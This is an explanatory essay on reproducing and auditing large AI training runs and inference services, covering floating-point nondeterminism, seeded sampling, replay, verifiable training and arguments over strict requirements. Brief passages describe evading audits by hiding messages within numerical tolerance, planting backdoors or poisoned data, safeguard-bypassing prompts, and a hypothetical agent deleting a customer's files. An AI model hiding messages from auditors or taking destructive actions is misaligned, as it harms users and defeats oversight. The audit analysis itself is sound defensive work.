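# Reproducibility and external auditing of large AI training runs and inference services

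## What it means to repeat and to audit an AI computation

Some people think AI systems should be deterministic, run in a single fixed sequence and be fully observable, so that anyone can repeat and inspect what they did. Others reply that no frontier system (one of the largest and most capable models of its day) could meet these requirements, so enforcing them would leave outsiders with nothing worth studying.

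Reproducing a computation means running it again and getting the same result, though people tend to confuse several senses of "the same". In an external audit, an independent party with access to non-public information checks a developer's claims. External study is broader and includes any research on a system by people outside the company that built it, with or without special access. Observability is how much of a system's inputs, internal states and actions is recorded or can be recomputed for inspection.

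### Training and serving on many chips

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training sets the weights in repeated steps. In each step, the developer's machines run a batch of text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that error (the gradient), and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce it. From time to time, the machines save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and training state.

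No single graphics processor (GPU) has enough memory to hold all of this. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA add up the memory needed for Llama-405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. The weights take about 810 gigabytes, the gradients 1,620, the running statistics that the update rule keeps for each weight 4,860, and the intermediate results of the calculation 5,575. The total is about 12,900 gigabytes.

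Developers split the work across many chips, usually in several ways at once. Data parallelism puts a copy of the model on each chip or group of chips, feeds each copy different text, and combines the gradients from all the copies. Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices across several chips, which each compute part of a multiplication and combine their results. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers of the model on different chips, and each chip passes its output to the next. Expert parallelism is used for mixture-of-experts models, in which a small routing network assigns each token to a few of many sub-networks ("experts"). Different chips hold different experts, and each token is sent to the chips that hold its assigned experts. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, has 685 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for any one token.

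Running the finished model for users is called inference, and this work also shares hardware. A server groups whatever requests are waiting into a batch and processes them together, because a chip that handles one request at a time wastes most of its capacity. The batch changes constantly as requests arrive and finish. According to *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026), a server may also cut a long prompt into chunks, reuse stored results from an earlier request with the same opening, or discard those results and recompute them.

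Batch size can change a model's answer, although it should not. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post about an open-source serving program, a user who submits the same prompt repeatedly may get different replies because batch size changes how the kernels split up their sums. (A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator chip.)

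### The order of addition

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited count of digits, and they round after every addition. The shortest demonstration of the consequences comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post of September 2025:

```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20  =  0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)  =  0.1
```

The number 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. At that size, the usual 64-bit format can represent only multiples of 16,384, so adding 0.1 changes nothing, and subtracting 1e20 afterwards leaves zero. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c does not always equal a + (b + c). In the same post, adding eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders gives 102 different totals, although their true sum is zero.

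A reduction is any step that combines many numbers into one. A language model performs many of them, since every entry in the product of two matrices is a long sum. For example, the exact sum of 0.1, 1e20, −1e20 and 0.1 is 0.2.

| How the program adds them | Result |
|---|---|
| One worker, left to right: ((0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20) + 0.1 | 0.1 every time |
| Two workers, fixed tree: (0.1 + 1e20) + (−1e20 + 0.1) | 0 every time |
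| A running total that takes each number as it arrives | 0, 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the run |

In the middle row, both workers add at the same moment, and either may finish first. The result is the same either way, because the program waits for both partial sums and always pairs the same numbers. The computation is therefore both parallel and deterministic. Determinism requires a fixed order for combining the numbers, and using a single thread is only one way to get it. A single thread doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Here its answer is off by half, while the tree loses the entire sum. The numbers inside a real model are usually much closer in size, so the differences are in the last few digits, but they arise the same way.

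Ordinary software already works like the middle row of the table. According to NVIDIA, the default summing routine in one of its core libraries combines numbers within each thread, then across groups of threads, then across larger blocks, in an order that does not depend on which thread runs fastest. The library also has a faster mode, which corresponds to the bottom row. It uses atomic additions, for which the hardware guarantees that every number is added to the total, but not when. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that nondeterminism in training typically comes from the order of accumulation, often because of atomic additions.

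The order of operations can stay fixed even when the number of workers changes. Intel's *Floating Point Conditional Numerical Reproducibility on CPU and GPU* documents a strict mode for some of the company's mathematical functions that returns identical bits when the number of threads changes. *Detent* (2026) cites kernels for tensor-parallel models that fix one reduction tree, so the outputs match however many chips share a matrix.

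Forms of parallelism differ in how much they add to this problem. Data parallelism adds gradients from many copies of the model, tensor parallelism adds partial products from several chips, and a mixture-of-experts layer adds the weighted outputs of the chosen experts. Each of these sums needs a fixed order to be reproducible. Pipeline parallelism only moves numbers from one chip to the next. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) supports this with experiments that ran one model in a pipeline across one, two and four GPUs and produced bit-identical output.

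### Recorded chance

Language models also use randomness that, unlike rounding, is deliberate. At each position the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws a token. Suppose "red" has a probability of 0.6 and "blue" 0.4, and the sampler picks "red" whenever the next random number is below 0.6. A draw of 0.37 gives "red".

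But the 0.37 comes from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure that turns a starting value (the seed) into a long stream of numbers with no visible pattern. If the operator records the seed and restarts the generator from it, 0.37 appears again in the same place. Qin and colleagues therefore treat sampling as a deterministic function of the logits and the sampler's state. If a chatbot gives two different answers to the same question, that doesn't show whether the operator could repeat either of them.

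A usable record of a computation's randomness names the library and its version along with the seed. The seed is shorthand for the random number generator's full internal state, which for the widely used Mersenne Twister consists of 624 integers and an index. Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness*, copied complete states between popular Python libraries and compared the resulting streams. Several libraries matched the original algorithm, but the version of the Philox generator in PyTorch, one of the main tools for building neural networks, did not.

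Rounding differences can also change which token is sampled. If one moves the probability of "red" from 0.6 to 0.5999999, almost every draw gives the same token as before, but occasionally one does not, and each later token depends on the earlier ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that even with random sampling turned off, so that models always picked the highest-scoring token, small differences early in a chain of reasoning could grow into a different argument and a different final answer.

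### Four senses of "the same result"

Determinism means that the same program with the same inputs, on the same machine and software, gives the same result every time. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. In the inference experiments in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, keeping the machine and software the same meant fixing the chip model, the software stack, the number format, the variant of each kernel and the degree of tensor parallelism. With these fixed and identical inputs, the outputs matched bit for bit.

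The awkward word in the definition is "inputs". As Thinking Machines Lab observes, a server can be deterministic with respect to the whole set of requests it is handling, while one user, who neither sees nor controls the others, gets varying answers. Qin and colleagues get round this by defining determinism from the side of the single request. They fix a configuration W: the weights, the number formats and everything in the platform that can affect a value. They then take two requests, r₁ and r₂, with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state, in any two runs under W. Let view(r) be the sequence of pairs (bits of the logits, token) that the system puts out for request r. The system is deterministic if, for every such pair,

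view(r₁) ≤ view(r₂) or view(r₂) ≤ view(r₁),

where ≤ means "is an opening part of". One run may stop earlier than the other, and the server may schedule the two quite differently, but wherever both have produced output, the bits and the token agree. Batch invariance, the condition that the number of requests processed alongside must not affect a request's result, is one part of this. Correctness is no part of it, as Qin and colleagues point out: a system can meet the definition while it computes something other than the model its makers intended.

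Bitwise reproducibility is a stronger condition that requires identical bits on different kinds of hardware. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) insist on the distinction in *OPEN-1B*, the report on a model whose training steps outsiders can check, because a run can repeat perfectly on one GPU and still produce different results on another type of GPU. Fixing the order of addition is not sufficient, because chips can also round differently. To compute a × b + c, some use one instruction that rounds once, while others multiply and then add, rounding twice. For sums, NVIDIA's library has a setting that gives the same answer on different GPUs by sorting the numbers into a fixed set of size ranges before adding them.

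Replay means running a recorded computation again from its logged inputs and state to check whether it produces the recorded result. It depends on determinism and a complete record. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) tested replay on software agents, programs in which a model works through a task by calling tools. When a state was rebuilt by replaying the recorded steps, the agent continued exactly as before. When a byte-identical snapshot of the state was loaded into a freshly seeded process, the agent departed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases at one rate of tool failure and in 20 of 24 at the other, presumably because the snapshot lacked the random number generator's position in its stream. A training run requires a longer record. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, lists the training code, the dataset, settings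 such as the learning rate, the random numbers actually drawn, the software from the framework down to the compiler, and the hardware with its interconnections.

Statistical reproducibility requires only that repeated runs support the same finding within a stated error, even if they differ in detail. Bertrand and colleagues imagine a researcher who trains one network several times and gets accuracies between 91 and 94 percent, except for one run at 74. To find out what went wrong in that run, the researcher has to repeat it exactly, then vary one source of randomness at a time: the shuffling of the data, the initial weights, and the random switching-off of units during training. To find out how often such runs happen, the researcher has to use new random seeds, because exact repetition would only give the same result again. *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (2017), a guide for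 scientists who write code, treats checking results across seeds as an integral part of computational research.

The wider literature uses these words loosely, which causes misunderstanding. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report from the 2019 reproducibility programme of the NeurIPS conference, defines "reproducible" work as work that someone redoes with the same data and the same tools. This definition assumes that a change of computer makes a negligible difference, whereas Donaghy and colleagues focus entirely on that difference.

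### What an outsider may want to know

Suppose a developer announces that its new model refused 98 of 100 requests for help with building a weapon.

An auditor can use exact replay to check whether the developer really ran the computation it describes. The auditor runs the test again with the same weights, prompts, seeds and software, and if all 100 transcripts come out identical, those inputs do produce those outputs. Hatta thinks no other form of audit is available for a model with a trillion parameters, since nobody can read the weights and see what they do. But a matching replay does not show that the developer ran the test only once. The developer could have run it fifty times and kept the most flattering log. It helps if, before the test, the developer publishes a commitment, which is a hash that fixes a record without revealing it. The auditor can then tell whether anyone has changed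 the seeds and prompts since.

Replay cannot show whether a finding would recur, because the same seeds will always yield the same 98 refusals. To test recurrence, an outsider needs new seeds, reworded requests and preferably a test run by somebody else. Small numerical differences between machines hardly matter here. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark for scientific analysis, makes the distinction explicit. Anyone with the released code, the seed and the documented setup can regenerate its test questions exactly, but it claims only partial reproducibility for the scores, since the companies behind proprietary models control the sampling and can change the system at any time. In Hatta's account, the Open Source AI Definition, a standard issued by the Open Source Initiative in 2024, requires enough information for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. This would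 let others test whether a finding recurs, but it could not prove that the published weights came from the published recipe.

Checking whether the developer's claim is true is harder still. The claim "This model refuses to help with weapons" covers far more than 100 prompts. The prompts may have been too easy, the scoring may have counted evasive but useful answers as refusals, and the version that the public uses may run under different instructions. A replay could match the original result perfectly despite any of these faults. Donaghy and colleagues similarly say that verifying every step of a training run does not remove bias from the model, though it does let an auditor be sure which data went in. Somebody still has to examine the data and the test to judge whether the data was suitable and whether the test measured what the developer said it measured.

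## The case for requiring exactly repeatable and inspectable systems

Supporters of a strict requirement want exact repetition so that engineers can explain faults, developers cannot blame numerical noise, outsiders can link a released model to its training data, and rivals can settle disputes without trusting each other. However, an auditor cannot judge from a matching replay whether a test was any good.

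### Explaining a fault

Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files in one run out of ten thousand. The log shows the command but not the calculation that led to it, because storing every intermediate number of every run would take far too much space. If engineers can repeat the run exactly, they can record those numbers the second time. They can then change one thing at a time, such as a sentence in the prompt, as with the bad training run that Bertrand and colleagues imagined. If they can only repeat the run roughly, the deletion might not happen again anyway, and they won't know whether their change prevented it.

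*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) proposed that developers should be able to read a system's operation as a series of pure, deterministic function calls, whose results depend only on their inputs. It also proposed that developers should be able to add instrumentation and rerun the system on the same inputs with the same result.

The instruments used to inspect a run must not change its arithmetic. If saving an intermediate result makes the software choose a different kernel, the sums may round differently and the agent may act differently. Replay also supplies only the numbers, and working out why they led to a deletion is a separate and often harder job.

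Exact repetition also helps engineers tell broken hardware from faulty software. If a deterministic step gives different bits the second time, either a component has failed or the record is missing an input. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026), which describes how to run models with identical results on different hardware, adds that when a machine fails partway through, another can redo its share and recover the exact bits. The cluster still needs a sound procedure for cutting off the failed machine and resuming the session.

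Developers have their own reasons to want repeatable systems. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* cites DeepSeek-V4 as evidence that frontier developers already prefer deterministic sums in training, for reproducibility and stability.

### Numerical noise as an excuse

If an auditor reruns a developer's computation and gets scores that differ in the fifth digit, the developer may well be right to blame rounding. But to accept that explanation, the auditor has to set a tolerance, and any tampering that changes the scores by less than the tolerance will also pass. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* describes this margin as "plausible deniability", which a dishonest operator could use to hide messages in a model's outputs or to run unreported work beside the reported work. The margin disappears if the auditor demands identical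 bits and the operator has to record everything that affects rounding.

This has already caused problems for checks on training. In a scheme called proof of learning, the trainer saves the model's weights at intervals, and a third party repeats the training and compares its weights with the saved ones. Honest repetitions differ slightly, so the scheme has to tolerate small errors, and several research groups have shown how to forge records that pass. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) looked for a way to remove the errors instead. They first confirmed that the usual precautions are not enough. Training still produced different results on three types of GPU with the same software version, the same seed and every deterministic setting switched on.

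Their remedy is to calculate with more digits than the model needs and round after each intermediate step, so that small differences between machines disappear. This fails when a value lies near a rounding boundary. If one machine gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in the close cases, and the auditor copies those choices. This way, Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights on all three GPU types when they trained an image classifier with 23 million parameters and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The experiment shows that exact agreement across different chips is possible, but it gives little evidence of how much overhead the method would add for frontier models, since DeepSeek-V3 is almost 6,000 times the size of that GPT-2 model.

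### Tying a model to its data

Projects such as Debian, a free operating system, have worked for more than a decade on reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the published source code and compare the result, bit for bit, with the program that Debian distributes. If the two match, nobody secretly added anything during compilation.

Hatta wants the same assurance for AI models, because publishing a model's components does not provide it. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework grades releases by how much the developer discloses. Even its most open class, which requires all 17 components to be published, does not guarantee that an outsider who retrains the model will get the same weights. Without that guarantee, a developer could leave a pirated archive off the list of training data, or a contractor could add poisoned examples, and nobody could tell from the release. A near match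 would not show whether this had happened, because undeclared data and rounding error can each produce a slightly different model.

Srivastava and colleagues imagine an education company that pays a service to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on its own teaching material. The service could add misinformation, plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that certain prompts set off), or stop early to save money. If the company becomes suspicious, it asks an auditor to repeat the training. The service and the auditor each hash every checkpoint and combine the hashes in a tree, whose top hash depends on all the others. If the top hashes match, the audit ends. Otherwise, they work down the tree, halving the disputed stretch each time, until they find the first checkpoint on which they differ. For a run with a million checkpoints, this takes about 20 comparisons. A judge with very little computing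 power can then rerun the training between that checkpoint and the one before it to see who is right, which also protects an honest service from a false accusation.

The procedure depends on exact equality, because two models that differ in a single bit have completely different hashes. Without exact equality, honest parties would disagree about the hashes almost from the first checkpoint.

Supporters sometimes claim that only exact replay can prove where a model came from, which is roughly right for now. Cryptographic proofs and tamper-resistant hardware that certifies which program it ran could also do this in principle, but both have serious weaknesses in practice. Srivastava and colleagues cite a proof system that needed 22 minutes to cover one training batch of 16 inputs for a modest image network, and they note that certifying hardware loses all its guarantees if an attacker extracts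 the secret key from a single GPU. A full replay takes as much computation as the original training, but OPEN-1B avoids some of this by letting outsiders check individual steps.

### A test that rivals can accept

If two engineers trust each other, one can judge a small discrepancy harmless and the other can accept that. Rival governments, or traders on opposite sides of a bet, have no engineer whom both sides would believe, so they need a test whose result requires no interpretation.

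Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe a commercial platform built on this idea. One intended use is a prediction market in which a model decides who won. The operator runs the model, signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the answer, and publishes it with an encrypted copy of both. For a fixed period, anyone can challenge the result. A committee then reruns the request on the same type of GPU, inside a protected environment that keeps the contents private, and each member votes on whether the bytes match. The operator loses a deposit unless at least two-thirds confirm the answer. Alves and colleagues, who work for the company behind the platform, say that one honest rerun is enough to detect fraud. To punish it, however, their design assumes that members holding two-thirds of the committee's financial stake are honest, so the parties still have to trust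 the committee even though the byte comparison is unambiguous.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers the same kind of test for treaties between states. It identifies six obstacles to replicating inference exactly and judges that "relatively straightforward methods" can remove each one. For example, an inspector can account for the effect of batch size by rerunning whole batches instead of single requests. Integer arithmetic removes the dependence on the order of addition, provided the totals don't overflow.

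Rerunning everything would double the computation, so *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* suggests rerunning random pieces and comparing hashes. Each comparison either passes or fails, but the inspector's confidence in the whole is still probabilistic. The paper's experiments involved only honest machines, so they don't show how well the method would work against an operator who is trying to cheat.

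### Reproducible builds as a requirement

Hatta has turned these ideas into a specification. It starts from copyleft, the licensing rule that anyone who distributes a program must also pass on its source code. Copyleft works because source code determines the finished program. Hatta's seven requirements aim to restore that link for artificial general intelligence, which the proposal defines as AI that can improve or replicate itself.

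1. The developer specifies, in machine-readable form, every input that a replay of training needs, with the exact training data and not just a description of it. The record also includes the optimizer's state at each checkpoint, and others can check its account of the software and hardware by hash.
2. Training is deterministic, so the declared inputs reproduce the declared model bit for bit, either directly or after a transformation known to be equivalent. Where scale makes this infeasible, the developer states a "reproducibility budget", which consists of the numerical tolerance and the statistical test used to certify it.
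3. The developer either ties the build to specific, disclosed hardware or supplies libraries that replace the nondeterministic operations.
4. Independent bodies retrain the model, or at least rerun it, and publish hashes of the results. Few users could do this themselves.
5. A system that modifies itself keeps a signed log, to which it can only add. The log covers every intermediate checkpoint, every change the system makes to its training code and every dataset it creates for its own use.
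6. Any training code that the system writes for itself must also give reproducible results. Hatta calls this a research target, since no existing design demonstrably meets it.
7. The whole scheme has to be affordable. It should begin with small, specialised models, use the cheaper forms of determinism, and let outsiders rebuild samples of a training run instead of all of it.

The tolerance in the second requirement is a large concession. It makes the rule usable for models too big to reproduce exactly, but it also brings back the margin that the argument about numerical noise was meant to eliminate. A developer with a loose tolerance could pass the test despite training on some undeclared data. Much therefore depends on who sets the tolerance and how tight it is, and Hatta leaves the tolerance to be stated with each training pipeline.

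Hatta also accepts that full reproducibility for a trillion-parameter model, at 2026 prices, is not a meaningful obligation for most organisations. Strict rules could help the largest companies by shutting out everyone who cannot afford to comply. Hatta would therefore adjust the requirements to a model's size and field of use, and have neutral, shared institutions do the checking. This makes the burden fairer, but exact tests would then reach the systems that are cheapest to test before those that outsiders have most reason to worry about. For advanced systems in government procurement, defence and safety-critical medicine, Hatta would insist on at least the first four requirements and phase in the fifth and sixth.

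### The precedent in aviation

None of these arguments requires a program to run in a single sequence, but the certification of aircraft software offers a closer parallel to that demand. CAST's *Multi-core Processors* (2016), a position paper by a group of certification authorities from several continents, explains that the main industry standards, DO-178B and DO-178C, covered only single-core processors that execute software sequentially. The standards predate the use in civil aircraft of multicore chips, which have several processing units (cores) that run programs at the same time. A manufacturer that kept only one core active could follow the existing guidance, but one that used several had no agreed way to show that the cores were safe together.

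The regulators worried most about interference. Programs on different cores share memory and internal connections, so one may have to wait while another uses them. A flight-control function that is fast enough when it runs alone might then miss its deadline. Contention can also change the order in which the chip carries out requests. The regulators' definition of determinism includes timing, as it requires a predictable outcome that occurs "in a specific period of time with repeatability".

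But staying with one core was not a lasting solution. CAST noted that many single-core processors would probably become obsolete and that equipment makers wanted to fit more functions into one device. CAST's paper had no official force, but EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) adopted its approach in European guidance, and the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) did the same in the United States. Both set out an acceptable way to comply with the rules, and manufacturers may propose another.

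The guidance covers the three most demanding of five assurance levels. The manufacturer documents which cores are active, how fast they run and how they share memory. It identifies every channel through which one program could disturb another and verifies its remedy for each. It shows that even worst-case demand for shared resources stays within capacity. It tests all the software running together on the actual processor, unless it has shown that the programs cannot disturb one another. It also plans for failures inside the chip. At the lowest of the three levels, the FAA drops the objectives on capacity and failure handling.

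Programs must also stay on the cores assigned to them at start-up. The guidance does not cover systems that move programs between cores at run time, though a manufacturer may be able to justify switching among configurations it has qualified in advance. Cores in lockstep run the same software on the same data so that the system can compare their outputs, and they are exempt from the objectives on interference between them.

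Aviation is therefore a good precedent for demanding evidence of predictable behaviour, but a poor one for banning parallel execution. Differences between aviation and AI also weaken the precedent. An aircraft computer must produce its answer on time, whereas an auditor can take a week over a replay and learn just as much. The guidance covers a processor with a fixed set of programs, while an inference service continually regroups its requests across many chips, which is much closer to the dynamic allocation that the regulators left out. Its objectives address accidental interference and hardware failure, but many supporters of exact replay worry that developers will lie.

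The biggest difference between testing aircraft software and testing language models is that aircraft engineers have written requirements for what each function should do. They test against these requirements, so predictable behaviour lets them rely on the results in flight. Nobody has written such requirements for every prompt that a language model might receive.

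## The case that strict requirements would block outside study

Opponents of strict rules can accept every benefit that supporters claim for exact repetition. They object that a rule demanding it would leave outsiders knowing less about frontier systems than they know now. Nobody seems to have defended the whole argument in print, so what follows is a reconstruction from claims that different authors have made separately, often for other purposes. It has four premises:

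1. Cost: frontier systems cannot run under the rules at a usable cost.
2. Substitution: a system that a developer rebuilds to comply is not the system that needs study.
3. Computing power: exact repetition is useless to people without the developer's computers.
4. Secrecy: full recording exposes trade secrets and private data, so developers would admit fewer outsiders.

### Two routes to the conclusion

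Suppose a law requires every computation of a developer's best model to be repeatable and recorded. If the cost premise is true, the developer can't run that model under the law. It can keep the model out of the law's reach, perhaps by using it only internally, or it can offer inspectors a slower or smaller version that complies. If the substitution premise is also true, outsiders who inspect that version will learn little about the real one. Together, the two premises support the strong conclusion that outsiders would have nothing worth studying.

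The arguments from computing power and secrecy support a weaker conclusion, that strict requirements would cost outsiders some access and give them nothing in return. This holds even if compliance is free, because developers would let fewer researchers in, and those who still got in couldn't make use of exact repetition.

| Premises that turn out to be false | What still follows |
|---|---|
| Cost, substitution or both | Outsiders lose access and gain nothing in return |
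| Computing power, secrecy or both | Developers withhold the real system or offer a stand-in |
| Secrecy, along with cost or substitution | Outsiders keep their access, but exact repetition doesn't help them |
| Computing power, along with cost or substitution | Fewer outsiders get in, but they can check more, so they may learn more or less overall |

If any single premise fails, opponents therefore still have the other route. The same is true if the premises about cost and substitution both fail, or if those about computing power and secrecy both fail. But if one premise from each route fails, opponents can no longer show that the rules would block outside study.

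The argument also assumes that developers decide who gets access. If the law gave auditors a right to access, developers could complain about exposing their secrets, but they couldn't refuse them access.

### Cost and substitution

The premise that strict requirements slow computation is plainly true if they demand that every operation run in a single fixed sequence. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and each parameter takes about two arithmetic operations. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* cites usage data in which an average request has about 5,400 tokens of prompt and 600 of reply, so such a request takes about 444 trillion operations. A processor that did four billion operations a second, one after another, would take about 31 hours to answer it.

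Determinism is much less demanding, since it allows parallel work. The published complaints are about speed. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reproducing the numerical behaviour of GPUs, says that guaranteed reproducibility often brings "significant slowdowns", and *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual method of making inference deterministic "fundamentally overconstrained". Neither paper claims that frontier systems could never run deterministically. Hatta looks at recent work on inference and calls exact reproducibility for large models a "tractable engineering problem".

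Whether a slower system is "usable" depends on who is using it and for what. A company can buy more chips to make up for a one-third slowdown, but a tenfold slowdown might end the service. An auditor who runs a few thousand test prompts could tolerate even the tenfold slowdown. Opponents therefore also need the substitution premise. Without it, the developer could run the slow version for the auditor and the fast one for everybody else.

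Making training reproducible can also make the model less capable. Donaghy and colleagues found that their reproducible matrix multiplications ran several times slower than the standard ones. Because of this and their limited resources, they trained OPEN-1B on about a tenth of the 4 trillion tokens used for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, and OPEN-1B scores lower on standard tests. A frontier developer with a fixed budget and the same slowdown would also have to choose between reproducibility and more training. If it chose reproducibility, the model that outsiders could check might lack the abilities that worried them.

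Other changes are smaller, such as the engine in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, which keeps the model but replaces the floating-point calculation. Kernels with a fixed order of addition change even less. They affect only the last few digits of the results, which on an ordinary server already vary with batch size. If the compliant version differs from the live service by no more than the service already varies from one minute to the next, it's hard to call it a different system.

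In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) make the fullest published case for something like the substitution premise. They argue that because a language model assigns probabilities to many possible replies, a service with one fixed reply per prompt hides most of the model's behaviour. A model that looks reliable on one set of prompts may fail when somebody rewords them. Some reasoning methods sample several arguments and take a vote on the answer, which achieves nothing if the samples are identical. Joshi and colleagues also warn that a prompt that gets past a deterministic model's safeguards once will do so every time.

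Critics' main safety concern is that strict requirements could hide rare outputs from auditors. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to a certain prompt once in a thousand random draws. If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, an auditor could send that prompt a million times and get the same harmless answer.

This is a good objection to a rule of one reply per prompt, but it doesn't apply to a rule that allows sampling and requires the developer to log the seeds. An auditor who makes 3,000 draws with different seeds has about a 95 percent chance of seeing the dangerous reply at least once, and can then replay that draw exactly. Joshi and colleagues miss this possibility because their definition of bitwise determinism excludes sampling.

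### Computing power and secrecy

Nobody seems to have published the computing-power premise so bluntly. *Hawkeye* comes close, observing that training and running the best models often takes "massive compute clusters", but it also discusses techniques that let a customer check a provider's work without redoing all of it.

The premise holds for repeating a frontier training run from start to finish, which hardly anyone outside the largest companies could pay for. It is much weaker if an outsider only has to repeat a sample of the steps or requests, or a short stretch that two parties dispute. An outsider also needs the model's weights to replay even one reply, and the developer of a closed model will not hand them over. The outsider could do the replay on the developer's own machines, but would then have to trust that those machines ran it as instructed.

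The secrecy premise starts from the need to keep some information confidential, which supporters of auditing also accept. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls many details relevant to safety and security "legitimately confidential". A full log of a chatbot service would contain its users' medical questions and business plans, and a full log of training would contain the company's methods. The intermediate numbers are sensitive too, because anyone with the inputs and outputs of a matrix multiplication for enough different cases can solve for the weights using simultaneous equations.

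However, keeping a record doesn't require showing it to people. A developer could keep the full log private, publish a commitment to it, and reveal only the parts that an auditor selects. The secrecy premise also assumes that even this would frighten developers into admitting fewer people, which is a prediction about how companies would behave that the technology does not guarantee.

### Doing without exact repetition

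A milder view is that strict requirements are unnecessary, whether or not they do harm. Financial auditors check a company's accounts without repeating the year's transactions. They compare a sample of invoices with bank records, question the staff, and ignore discrepancies too small to matter. Scientists likewise don't expect two laboratories to get identical numbers. If one laboratory finds that a model refuses 98 of 100 dangerous requests and another, using new random seeds, finds 96, the results agree well enough, since chance alone often produces a gap of that size.

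Joshi and colleagues describe two goals for language models that are weaker than bit-for-bit identity. Distributional reproducibility, a kind of statistical reproducibility, requires each possible outcome to keep roughly the same frequency across seeds, hardware and batch sizes. Semantic stability allows the wording to change as long as the meaning or the task result stays the same. They also note that researchers usually train a model several times and report the overall results, because fully deterministic training can be very expensive.

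On this view, access matters more than repetition. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* proposes giving outside researchers the minimum access their work needs, for instance through an API, while the developer keeps the weights. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors see internal records and interview staff, and want audit procedures to be reproducible where feasible.

Under the milder view, supporters of strict rules are right that published information is not enough and that exact repetition has real uses. Joshi and colleagues include debugging, regression testing (checking that a software change hasn't broken anything) and certain scientific audits among those uses. The milder view also holds that opponents are right that a live service can remain unrepeatable and that developers have secrets worth protecting, but that neither point justifies keeping auditors out.

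Under the milder view, a cheat can hide within the tolerance, which may have to be wide. Joshi and colleagues cite research in which accuracy on the same tests varied by double-digit percentages between runs that should have been identical. Averaging over many runs narrows the uncertainty about a model's typical behaviour, but it can't establish whether somebody altered one particular run. The milder view is therefore persuasive, and even preferable to exact replay, for judging whether a finding would recur, but it is much less useful to somebody who suspects fraud.

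### Rules on execution and rules on records

A rule can keep exact replay possible without slowing the system down by governing what the operator records about a computation instead of how the computation runs.

The mandatory settings for the platform that Alves and colleagues describe govern execution. Operators have to use exact driver versions, avoid atomic additions and switch off autotuners, which search for the fastest kernel on a given machine. With these settings, every honest run produces the same bytes.

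A rule on records lets the run proceed as usual but requires a log of whatever affected the result. For example, the running total that adds 0.1, 1e20, −1e20 and 0.1 in order of arrival may come to 0, 0.1 or 0.2. If the numbers arrive as 1e20, −1e20, 0.1, 0.1, the total is 0.2. If the program logs that order, anyone can add the numbers again in the same order and get 0.2. The original run can still work in parallel and add the numbers as they arrive, and only the replay has to follow the recorded order.

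For inference on NVIDIA chips, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* lists what the operator has to record: the hardware and software conditions that its experiments held fixed, the exact weights, the division of the model among chips (separately for reading the prompt and for generating the reply), the sampler's settings and seed, and the batch size for each pass through the model. Most of this stays fixed while a service is running. The batch size changes, but recording it takes only one whole number per pass. In the paper's experiments, the content of the other requests in a batch never affected the request under test, so an auditor needs to know how many there were but not what they contained. If the server reads some prompts while generating other replies in the same pass, the log must also include each request's length and stage.

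*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a similar approach for training, an "event tape" that records the order of events in an asynchronous run so that engineers can replay the run bit for bit.

This kind of record still requires some control over execution. It works only if the kernels avoid atomic additions, because an ordinary log does not capture their order.

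A replay may also fail to expose a false log. In the same experiments, neighbouring batch sizes sometimes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. An operator who reported four requests but processed five could then pass the check. Batch-invariant kernels make this worse because they remove the effect of batch size on the output. A strict rule on execution could therefore destroy evidence useful to an auditor. The paper suggests that operators might even have to use kernels whose rounding depends on whatever the inspectors want to verify.

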